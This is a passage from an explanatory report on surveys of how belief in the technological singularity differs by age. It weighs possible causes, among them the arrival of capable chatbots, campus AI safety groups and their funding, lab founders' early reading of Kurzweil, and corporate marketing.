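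Most participants were not keen. Their feelings averaged 2.61, below the midpoint of 3, and their fear averaged 3.38. The researchers also calculated how each answer correlated with age, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one:

| Attitude | Correlation with age |
|---|---|
| Positive feelings about the singularity | −0.19 |
| Expecting good consequences from it | −0.18 |
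| Expecting bad consequences from it | 0.06 |
| Fear of it | 0.14 |
| Positive attitude to AI in general | −0.06 |

Older participants felt slightly less positive about a singularity and expected less good from it, but their attitudes to AI in general hardly differed. Only the first two differences are statistically significant.

The effect on feelings is small. If it holds evenly across ages, two people aged 31 and 57 would typically differ by about a third of a point on the five-point scale. Since the average was well below the midpoint, even the younger of the two would probably feel slightly negative. With only 159 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.34 to −0.04, so the effect could be large enough to matter or too small to.

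The study found no significant link between age and fear, but the correlation of 0.14 narrowly missed significance, and a larger study might find that older people are slightly more afraid. Differences between men and women were clearer, with men reporting less fear and more positive feelings. A survey of young transhumanists, about nine in ten of them men, would therefore make young people look more enthusiastic than they are.

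### National polls by age

Large national polls can compare young and old people more reliably, but their questions are mostly about AI as it exists now. The age gap is widest in the use of AI. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 66% of Americans aged 18 to 29 used AI chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over.

There is no sign that the gap grew in two years, though Pew worded its 2024 question slightly differently. Use rose by 11 points in both the youngest group, from 55% in 2024, and the oldest, from 12%. It rose most among people aged 30 to 49, from 41% to 61%.

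Using a chatbot is only indirect evidence that someone has heard of the singularity. A student can use one every day to summarize reading without encountering the idea that machines might design better machines. In a national survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that knowledge of AI was "broad, but not deep". Most adults said they had at least a basic understanding, but just under half could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people.

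In February 2026, younger adults were also more likely than older ones to trust AI, but only a minority of each age group trusted it at least a fair amount (YouGov, 2026). Sullivan had guessed at the same pattern in 1997, writing that enthusiasm might be much more common among the young and still be rare.

Young people are, if anything, more pessimistic than older people about whether AI will do good. Pew Research Center headed one of its charts with the finding that young adults are more sceptical about AI's future impact, while older adults are more unsure. Young people may look more sceptical partly because more of them have made up their minds. For example, if 45% of young people expected AI to do harm and 25% expected it to do good, compared with 35% and 20% of older people, the young would look more pessimistic, but pessimists would make up 64% of those with an opinion in both groups.

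Polls disagree on whether younger or older people are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, reports that seven in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, with Generation Z, the youngest adults, the most pessimistic. In May, CBS News (2026) found that most people of all ages expected fewer jobs, but young people were less likely to expect this than older people.

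Both polls can be roughly right. The CBS poll had 2,064 participants, of whom perhaps 400 were under 30, so its figure for young people could easily be off by five points. Pollsters also divide people into age groups differently. If two careful polls taken within two months rank the generations in opposite orders, the difference between the generations is probably small.

In May 2026, 60% of adults under 30 told YouGov that they were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they relied on, a larger share than among older adults. In the same poll, young people were less concerned than older people about how fast AI was developing and who would gain from it. Whether young people are more or less worried therefore depends on the concern in question. Retired people, for example, can't lose a job to AI but can still dislike the speed of change.

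Söderberg's prediction was at best half right. The children of the computer generation have adopted AI faster than their parents and are less troubled by its pace, but hardly anyone would call their view of it "warm and cozy".

### Awareness, belief and approval side by side

The table sets out the main results under the three headings. A dash means that the survey has no result that fits.

| Survey | Who answered | Awareness or use | Belief | Approval |
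|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2011 | 1,090 users, median age 25 | – | Singularity by 2080 (median) | – |
| Purdue University, 2014 | 750 students | – | – | Superintelligent computers: 43% "dawn", 37% "doom" |
| YouGov, 2022 | US adults | 27% had heard a lot about AI | 15%: computers are already more intelligent than people | AI: 43% good for society, 30% bad |
| LessWrong, 2023 | 558 users, median age 29 | – | Singularity by 2040 (median) | – |
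| *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, 2024 | 273 undergraduates | Almost 90% used generative AI | About 40%: AI more capable than people in almost all regards within 30 years | – |
| YouGov, 2024 | 1,113 US adults | 46% had heard a lot about AI | 30%: computers are already more intelligent than people | AI: 33% good for society, 37% bad |
| Coelho and colleagues, 2025 | 159 US adults | – | – | Older people slightly less positive about a singularity |
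| Pew Research Center, 2026 | US adults | Chatbot use: 66% at 18–29, 23% at 65 and over | – | Young more sceptical about AI's impact, old more unsure |

The two YouGov rows show why the columns have to be separate. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose by 19 points, and the share who thought computers were already more intelligent than people doubled. But among those who had heard of AI, the share who thought it would be good for society fell by 10 points.

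Older people must have changed their beliefs too. Adults under 30 make up about a fifth of American adults, so for them to produce a 15-point rise by themselves, about three quarters of them would have had to change their answer in two years while nobody older did. Even if sampling error exaggerated the rise and it was really 10 points, half of them would have had to switch. Young people may still have shifted more than older people.

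The public was still divided in 2026, when YouGov asked Americans to compare AI's thinking with that of various people. The share who said AI was better at thinking than humans was only four points higher than the share who said it was worse. Respondents were almost evenly split, 30% to 29%, on whether AI thinks better than the average college professor, but were far surer that it thinks better than the average toddler.

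The evidence about young people is weakest in the belief column, which has figures for students and for adults of all ages but none comparing young adults with older ones. The age comparisons cover only use and approval. Young people use AI far more than older people, trust it somewhat more, and are no more hopeful about what it will do. Using AI more may not make them readier to believe in superintelligence, because heavy users also see its mistakes most often.

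### Has anyone asked the same question at both ends?

LessWrong came closest to measuring whether young people moved from dismissal to acceptance. In 2009, 2011 and 2023, it asked its users when the singularity would happen. Their predictions moved decades earlier, but this doesn't show a move from dismissal to acceptance, because those who gave a date in 2011 already expected a singularity.

YouGov repeated its question about computers becoming more intelligent than people, but only from 2022 to 2024, long after any early dismissal. None of these surveys asked ordinary young people the same question about the singularity both before 2012 and after ChatGPT. Young people probably moved toward acceptance, since belief rose among the whole public, which includes them. How far they moved is unknown, as is whether they had first dismissed the idea outright or never thought about it.

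Researchers have begun to repeat surveys and report the results by age. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two national surveys of more than 1,300 adults each, one in February and March and the other in June and July, with the same core questions and separate results for each age group. Five months is too short to show whether a generation has changed its mind, but if the centre keeps asking, researchers will be able to make the comparison properly in the 2040s. Asking today's forty-year-olds what they thought of the singularity at twenty would be a poor substitute, because people remember their old opinions badly and many forty-year-olds had not heard of the singularity at that age.

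## Why might younger people have become readier to accept it?

In the two years after ChatGPT came out, many more Americans came to think that computers were already more intelligent than people. The polls don't show whether young people's views changed more than everyone else's, so whatever changed people's minds may have affected all ages equally. We would need to look for a cause that affected the young more only if their views had changed more.

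### Age, period and cohort effects

Researchers who compare generations distinguish three kinds of difference. An age effect comes from how old people are, for instance if they become harder to convince with age. A period effect comes from when people are surveyed, because a war or a new product can change minds at every age. A cohort effect comes from when people were born, as when those who grew up in hard times stay thrifty for life.

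In an invented example, belief in a coming singularity rises from 10% to 50% among the young between 2001 and 2026, and from 5% to 45% among the old. Both groups rise by 40 points and the gap between them stays at 5, so the change over the period is common to both age groups. Someone who interviewed only young people would wrongly attribute it to their generation. If belief among the old had risen only to 15%, the gap would have grown to 35 points, and we would need to explain what was different about the young.

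A single poll can't separate the three effects. Suppose a 2026 poll finds that 50% of 25-year-olds, 30% of 50-year-olds and 10% of 75-year-olds believe in the singularity. The table gives three histories, also invented, that would each produce this result.

| What happened | Aged 25 in 2001 | Aged 50 in 2001 | Aged 75 in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Age:** people lose the belief as they get older | 50% | 30% | 10% |
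| **Cohort:** people keep the belief they grew up with | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| **Period, added to age:** events raised belief by 8 points at every age | 42% | 22% | 2% |

If the difference is due to age, young people are exactly as likely to accept the idea as they were in 2001. If it is due to when people were born, 25-year-olds are more likely to accept it than 25-year-olds used to be, although no individual has changed their mind. In that case, 30% of the people who were 25 in 2001 accepted the idea then, and 30% of them still accept it at 50, in 2026.

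Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* recommends using at least 50 years of data, so that the data cover several generations at the same stages of life. For the same reason, Pew compares today's young adults with young adults in the past rather than with today's older adults, as the Survey Center on American Life's *Generation Z and the Transformation of American Adolescence* explains.

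Polls alone, even over decades, cannot separate the effects of age, year of birth and year of survey. This is known as the identification problem, and it arises because any two of these numbers determine the third. Suppose belief rises by one point a year at every age. Events might be persuading everyone at that rate. Alternatively, people born in each year might be one point readier to believe than those born the year before, while everyone also gains a point with each year of age. Both explanations give the same figure for every age in every year, so researchers could not tell from any poll which was right.

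Pew addresses this problem with a statistical model that treats each generation and each survey year as a separate group, which works only if its assumptions hold. Using nearly 60 years of US census data, Pew estimated that 38% of a set of young adults would be married if they were all Millennials, and 68% if they had all been born by 1945. That looks like a real cohort effect. But when Pew applied the same method to how often young adults move house, an apparent difference between generations disappeared.

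Sudden changes are easier to explain than gradual ones. YouGov found that the share of Americans who thought computers were already more intelligent than people doubled between 2022 and 2024. Most of that rise had to be a period effect, because people aged only two years in that time and those who turned 18 made up only about 3% of adults. Slower changes usually have mixed causes. In *You Would Choose Now*, Downey gives the example of support for a law letting homeowners refuse a buyer because of race, which fell from about 65% in 1973 to below 20% in 2024. Some people changed their minds, and younger people with different views replaced older ones.

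### Seeing capable systems, and using them

If people came to believe in the singularity because they saw what AI could do, belief should have jumped soon after impressive releases, among long-standing doubters as well as newcomers. This is roughly what happened. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers brought their estimated date for human-level machines forward by more than a decade, and Hofstadter changed his mind in his seventies.

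The researchers' other answers show that between 2022 and 2023 they became surer of human-level AI, but not much surer of an intelligence explosion. This also fits the idea that people were learning from what they saw, because someone who talks to ChatGPT sees that a machine can write but does not see a machine design a better one.

Events in 2026 seem to have had a similar effect on people starting their careers. Kairos, which recruits and trains people for AI safety work, reports that applications to its research programme SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Many applicants said Claude Mythos or the break-in at Hugging Face had prompted their interest. Kairos has an interest in showing growing demand, and better advertising could explain some of the rise. It also admits that more of the applications were weak. Still, the applicants' own explanations are better evidence that these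 events had an effect than the rise in numbers alone.

Young people also use AI more than older people do, which could have made them more likely to believe in a singularity, though even a strong effect would produce only a modest gap in belief. If using a chatbot made people 20 percentage points more likely to believe, the 43-point difference in use between the youngest and oldest American adults would produce a gap of about 9 points.

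To test whether using AI makes people readier to accept the singularity, a researcher would have to compare users with non-users of the same age. Even then, any difference might arise because people who already expect a lot from AI are quicker to try it. The Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 used AI heavily but were no more inclined than the general public to expect superhuman machines by mid-century, which is a reason not to assume that use leads to belief.

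### Childhood computers, fiction and games

Yudkowsky's explanation in 1997 was that people who grew up with computers had watched them get faster every year, so a singularity would seem to them an obvious conclusion. If he was right about this cohort effect, belief should depend on year of birth and should have risen gradually, starting before ChatGPT was released.

The people he had in mind are now in middle age. If growing up with computers makes people readier to believe in the singularity, those in their forties should be about as ready to believe in it as those in their twenties, and belief should drop among people over about 55, few of whom had a computer at home as children. The national polls compare use and approval by age, but not belief, so they can't confirm this.

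The figures on chatbot use don't fit well with an explanation based on upbringing. Americans aged 30 to 49 were 14 points behind the under-30s in using chatbots in 2024, but only 5 points behind in 2026. They narrowed the gap as adults, so their upbringing explains neither the earlier gap nor the change.

The lesson that children supposedly learned was also easier to learn in the 1980s and 1990s, when computers were visibly getting faster. Processor clock speeds have risen far more slowly since about 2005, and the improvements a teenager noticed in the 2010s were mostly small ones, such as slightly better phone cameras. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, people now in their twenties had less cause than he did to grow up expecting a singularity.

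Fiction is more likely to have made the idea familiar. Geraci argued in 2010 that novelists such as Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow spread the idea even when they wrote about what could go wrong, because they made it "familiar and comfortable" for readers. Doctorow, for example, wrote a murder mystery about uploaded minds. Games also let people act out the idea. In Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017), the player plays as an AI that makes paperclips until it has used up the universe.

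But older people had such stories too. In the interview *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel says he first encountered the idea of smart machines in science fiction, "like most people in my generation", and names the original *Star Trek*. People who saw the murderous computer HAL in *2001* as students in 1968 are now nearly eighty. Fiction therefore can't easily explain a difference between generations, or why belief rose so quickly after 2022.

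Familiarity can also make an idea easier to dismiss. Huang, for instance, argued that governments should ignore fears about AI because they were "science fiction". Stories probably helped people recognize the idea when it began to appear in the news, but recognizing an idea doesn't mean believing it.

### Campus groups and their funders

Some students in one Stanford class worried about superhuman AI several years before ChatGPT. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a *Washington Post* report by Nitasha Tiku reprinted in the *Anchorage Daily News*, describes a course on preventing human extinction that Paul Edwards helped to develop from 2018. Edwards, who had studied nuclear war and climate change, expected students to worry about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but he found that some were more concerned that AI would become as smart as people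 and destroy them.

Donors had already begun to fund work on this concern. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, made risks from advanced AI a priority in 2016. By 2023 it had spent nearly half a billion dollars preparing people to work on them, according to Tiku's report. It gave Edwards and his colleague Steve Luby more than $1.5 million for a research initiative at Stanford. It separately gave $1.5 million to Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang. In its note on that grant, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*, the foundation said it hoped to "build a pipeline for younger researchers".

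Much of the later money went to students. The leader of a university group could receive up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for the group's expenses. AI safety groups appeared on about 20 American and European campuses in a year and a half. The groups ran reading groups, gave away books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and helped members find jobs.

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy handed most of this funding to Kairos, as Covarrubias and Topaz announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (2025). In 2026 Kairos raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) for its next two years. By then it had gone from supporting 15 student organizers a semester to more than 100.

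Critics think the money has distorted the debate. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, told Tiku that "the conversation is just hijacked", leaving less attention for harms such as racist lending algorithms. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions hold together a single community with shared moral beliefs and its own ways of producing knowledge. Edwards complained of "an alternate universe" in which people posted readable arguments online and revised them in response to comments, without review by academic experts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a similar criticism but grants that researchers who built their own institutions also escaped some of academia's faults.

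The recruitment plans of the Stanford group's founder, Gabriel Mukobi, gave the critics some support. He planned to "funnel" the most promising students from a broad group into AI safety work and to avoid approaching AI professors who didn't share the group's concerns. Though sensible for recruiting, this approach was a poor way to test the group's views. When students have read the same free books and discussed them with people paid by the same donor, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the conclusion separately.

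Open Philanthropy answered that it paid for this work because others were neglecting it, as they had neglected pandemics before the coronavirus. That may be a reasonable motive for a donor, but it doesn't show whether students would have found the arguments convincing without the money.

Mukobi's history fits both sides. When he first heard that AI could wipe out humanity, as a sophomore on a gap year, he found it hard to believe. He then joined Stanford's club for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had made AI risk one of its main causes. By 2022 AI was advancing so quickly that the warnings began to seem prescient to him. It is hard to tell whether the club's arguments or the advances in AI would have been enough alone to convince him.

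The groups are also too small to have changed a generation's views. About 100 students had completed the Stanford group's discussion courses by mid-2023, well under 1% of the university's students. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, count groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Even if all 6,000 of SPAR's applicants had been American students, they would have been about one in three thousand of the country's students.

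The groups have much more influence on who works in the field. Chin and Rodskog cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common influence on their careers. Kairos found about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs in AI safety after its programmes. These people write reports, advise politicians and speak to journalists, so the groups may have affected what other young people hear about AI. But the groups teach that superhuman AI could be a catastrophe, which would make students readier to believe in a singularity without making them want one.

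### The readers who founded laboratories

Some early readers of Kurzweil went on to build the AI systems that later impressed many other people. One of them, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he formed his beliefs about AGI around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book persuaded him that computing power and the amount of data would both grow exponentially for decades.

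Legg reasoned that this growth would give people an incentive to find algorithms that could use it. Better algorithms would make computing power and data more valuable, which would attract more investment in all three. He thought that in the 2020s developers would be able to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI.

People often remember their past views as wiser than they were, but a 2011 blog post by Legg records what he believed at the time. In it he left his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged, with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. This was before the advances of 2012 that drew most investors to neural networks. The post confirms that he held the belief early, but not that he got it from Kurzweil's book.

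The evidence about other founders is weaker. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, Daniela Amodei remembers that her brother Dario first became interested in AI in college, after reading *The Singularity Is Near*. The dates fit, since the book came out in 2005 and he graduated in 2006, but this is her recollection, not his. Buteau's *Lessons from John Schulman* lists the same book as an influence on Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, but it summarizes other people's interviews. In *My path to OpenAI*, Greg Brockman instead credits Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines. He tried to write a chatbot and got it to talk convincingly about the weather, but gave up because nobody knew how to make one work.

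These accounts also come from readers who succeeded. Many others read Kurzweil and did nothing about it, but journalists don't interview them about what they read in college. The accounts show that the idea motivated some important people, but not that Kurzweil's readers usually became founders.

Legg thinks DeepMind's example lent "some credibility" to work on AGI safety. AGI was still a fringe term in the company's early years. DeepMind's first safety researcher, hired around 2013, had already published on the subject but agreed to work on it only part-time because he feared for his career. A student who chose the same work in 2026 could apply to several of the world's most valuable companies. That change probably affected the young more than the old, because the young were still choosing careers.

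But the products may have mattered more than prestige. Legg had believed in AGI for two decades, but most people paid attention only when they could use a chatbot themselves.

### The same idea in plainer words

The version Legg took from Kurzweil did not include uploaded minds or immortality. Others have since restated the idea in the language of business and research. In a 2025 essay quoted by Fortune, Altman imagines doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". In an internal memo that year, Dario Amodei wrote that most AI progress would come from AI itself.

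Clark reproduces a 2026 statement in which co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, among others, ask the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". "Automated AI development" is very close to what Good described in 1965, but the term sounds like an ordinary policy topic.

A claim with fewer parts is easier to believe. Suppose someone thinks an intelligence explosion has a 40% chance of happening, and that if it does, there is a 25% chance that people will upload their minds. They would give Kurzweil's combined prediction only a 10% chance. A person could therefore reject "the singularity" in 2005 and accept "automated AI research" in 2026 without changing any of their views.

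Age groups may regard the idea differently because they first met it in different forms. Many people now over 40 first met it as a promise of immortality, perhaps on the cover of *Time* in 2011. Someone who is 20 may have met it as a warning about AI companies, which gives them much less to object to.

The plainer version has not entirely replaced the old one. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei predicted that AI would eventually double the human lifespan, and Altman still says that the singularity will be "awesome for the world". But people can believe that AI will soon do most AI research without accepting these hopes.

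### Altman's lunch table and the sceptics' account

When Altman declared in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, he also described how attitudes had changed. He recalled that he and others used to talk about this moment at the lunch table, but not seriously (ABC News). Ten years earlier, the idea had "seemed very improbable" to him (IBTimes UK, *What Is the Singularity*). *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman and his colleagues had not expected to see it themselves.

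Altman was there, so his recollection is some evidence that even people who worked on AI could once mention the singularity only half-seriously. But he was describing only his own colleagues, ten years later, and he runs a company that looks more impressive if its success once seemed impossible.

Other evidence complicates the story. Ten years before the interview, Altman had helped found a laboratory to build AGI, and before that he had publicly warned about superhuman machine intelligence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that writings about AI doom inspired him to found OpenAI. In the July interview, he said he had been waiting for this his "whole life".

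These statements don't have to conflict. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman called the company's original aim "crazy, unlikely, and unprecedented", and people do joke about long shots they have staked their careers on, so his colleagues' jokes were not the same as dismissal. He was 31 in 2016 and 41 when he gave the interview, so his story is about people who changed their minds as they approached middle age and isn't evidence about students.

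Sceptics have a simpler explanation, that more people believe because companies have kept telling them to. Bloomberg Businessweek notes the suspicion that AI companies talk about danger to make their technology look powerful. Some people called the break-in at Hugging Face a marketing stunt, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and IBTimes UK reports that critics accused Altman of selling hype and fear at once. Repetition can persuade people even without good arguments, since psychologists have found many times that people rate a statement as truer if they have heard it before.

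Altman's gradual version of the singularity is also easy to repeat. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the transformation begins while daily life still seems normal, people can treat each new capability as another sign that it has arrived. Kurzweil's version requires an unmistakable break, so people could tell if it hadn't happened.

The timing is consistent with this account. Between 2022 and 2024, Americans heard much more about AI, and more of them came to believe that computers were already more intelligent than people. But people don't always bet on a claim they have heard many times. A Polymarket post about Altman's declaration drew more than 2 million views. Traders on the site, where people bet on future events, gave only an 11% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year.

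Marketing is also a weak explanation for who changed their minds. Hofstadter had nothing to sell and had resisted Kurzweil's publicity for years, and he said he changed his mind because of what the programs could do. The publicity probably spread the belief further and faster, but it would have been much less persuasive if the chatbots hadn't worked.

### Ranking the explanations

The table puts the explanations in order of how well the evidence supports them as causes of wider belief among young people.

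| Explanation | Kind of effect | Support | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People saw capable systems | Period | Good | Polls on belief just before and after major releases, by age |
| Marketing and repetition | Period | Fair | An experiment that varies publicity and use separately |
| Plainer wording | Period | Fair | A poll that gives each version of the idea to a random half |
| Founders' prestige | Period | Fair for the founders' own reading, weak for its effect on the young | The same claim shown with and without a founder's name |
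| Campus groups and donors | Period, among students | Good for a few thousand people, weak for a generation | Surveys of universities before and after a group starts |
| Young people use AI more | Period, stronger among the young | Weak | Repeated surveys of the same people as they take up AI |
| Growing up with computers | Cohort | Weak | Belief by year of birth over several decades |
| Fiction and games | Mostly awareness | Weak | Belief among players and readers before and after |

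The top two are the hardest to separate, because companies release a product and advertise it in the same week. A researcher could separate them by randomly assigning people who have never used AI to three groups. One would use a capable AI agent for a month, another would read news about AI for a month without using it, and the third would do neither. If the readers came to believe in the singularity as much as the users did, the sceptics would have a strong case.

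The campus explanation is now unusually easy to test. Chin and Rodskog have published a list of universities without AI safety groups where they hope to start some, including Duke and the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers could survey students at all the listed universities, repeat the survey two years later, and compare the universities where a group started with the rest. They would need to include students who never attend a meeting, because those who join are likely to have believed already.
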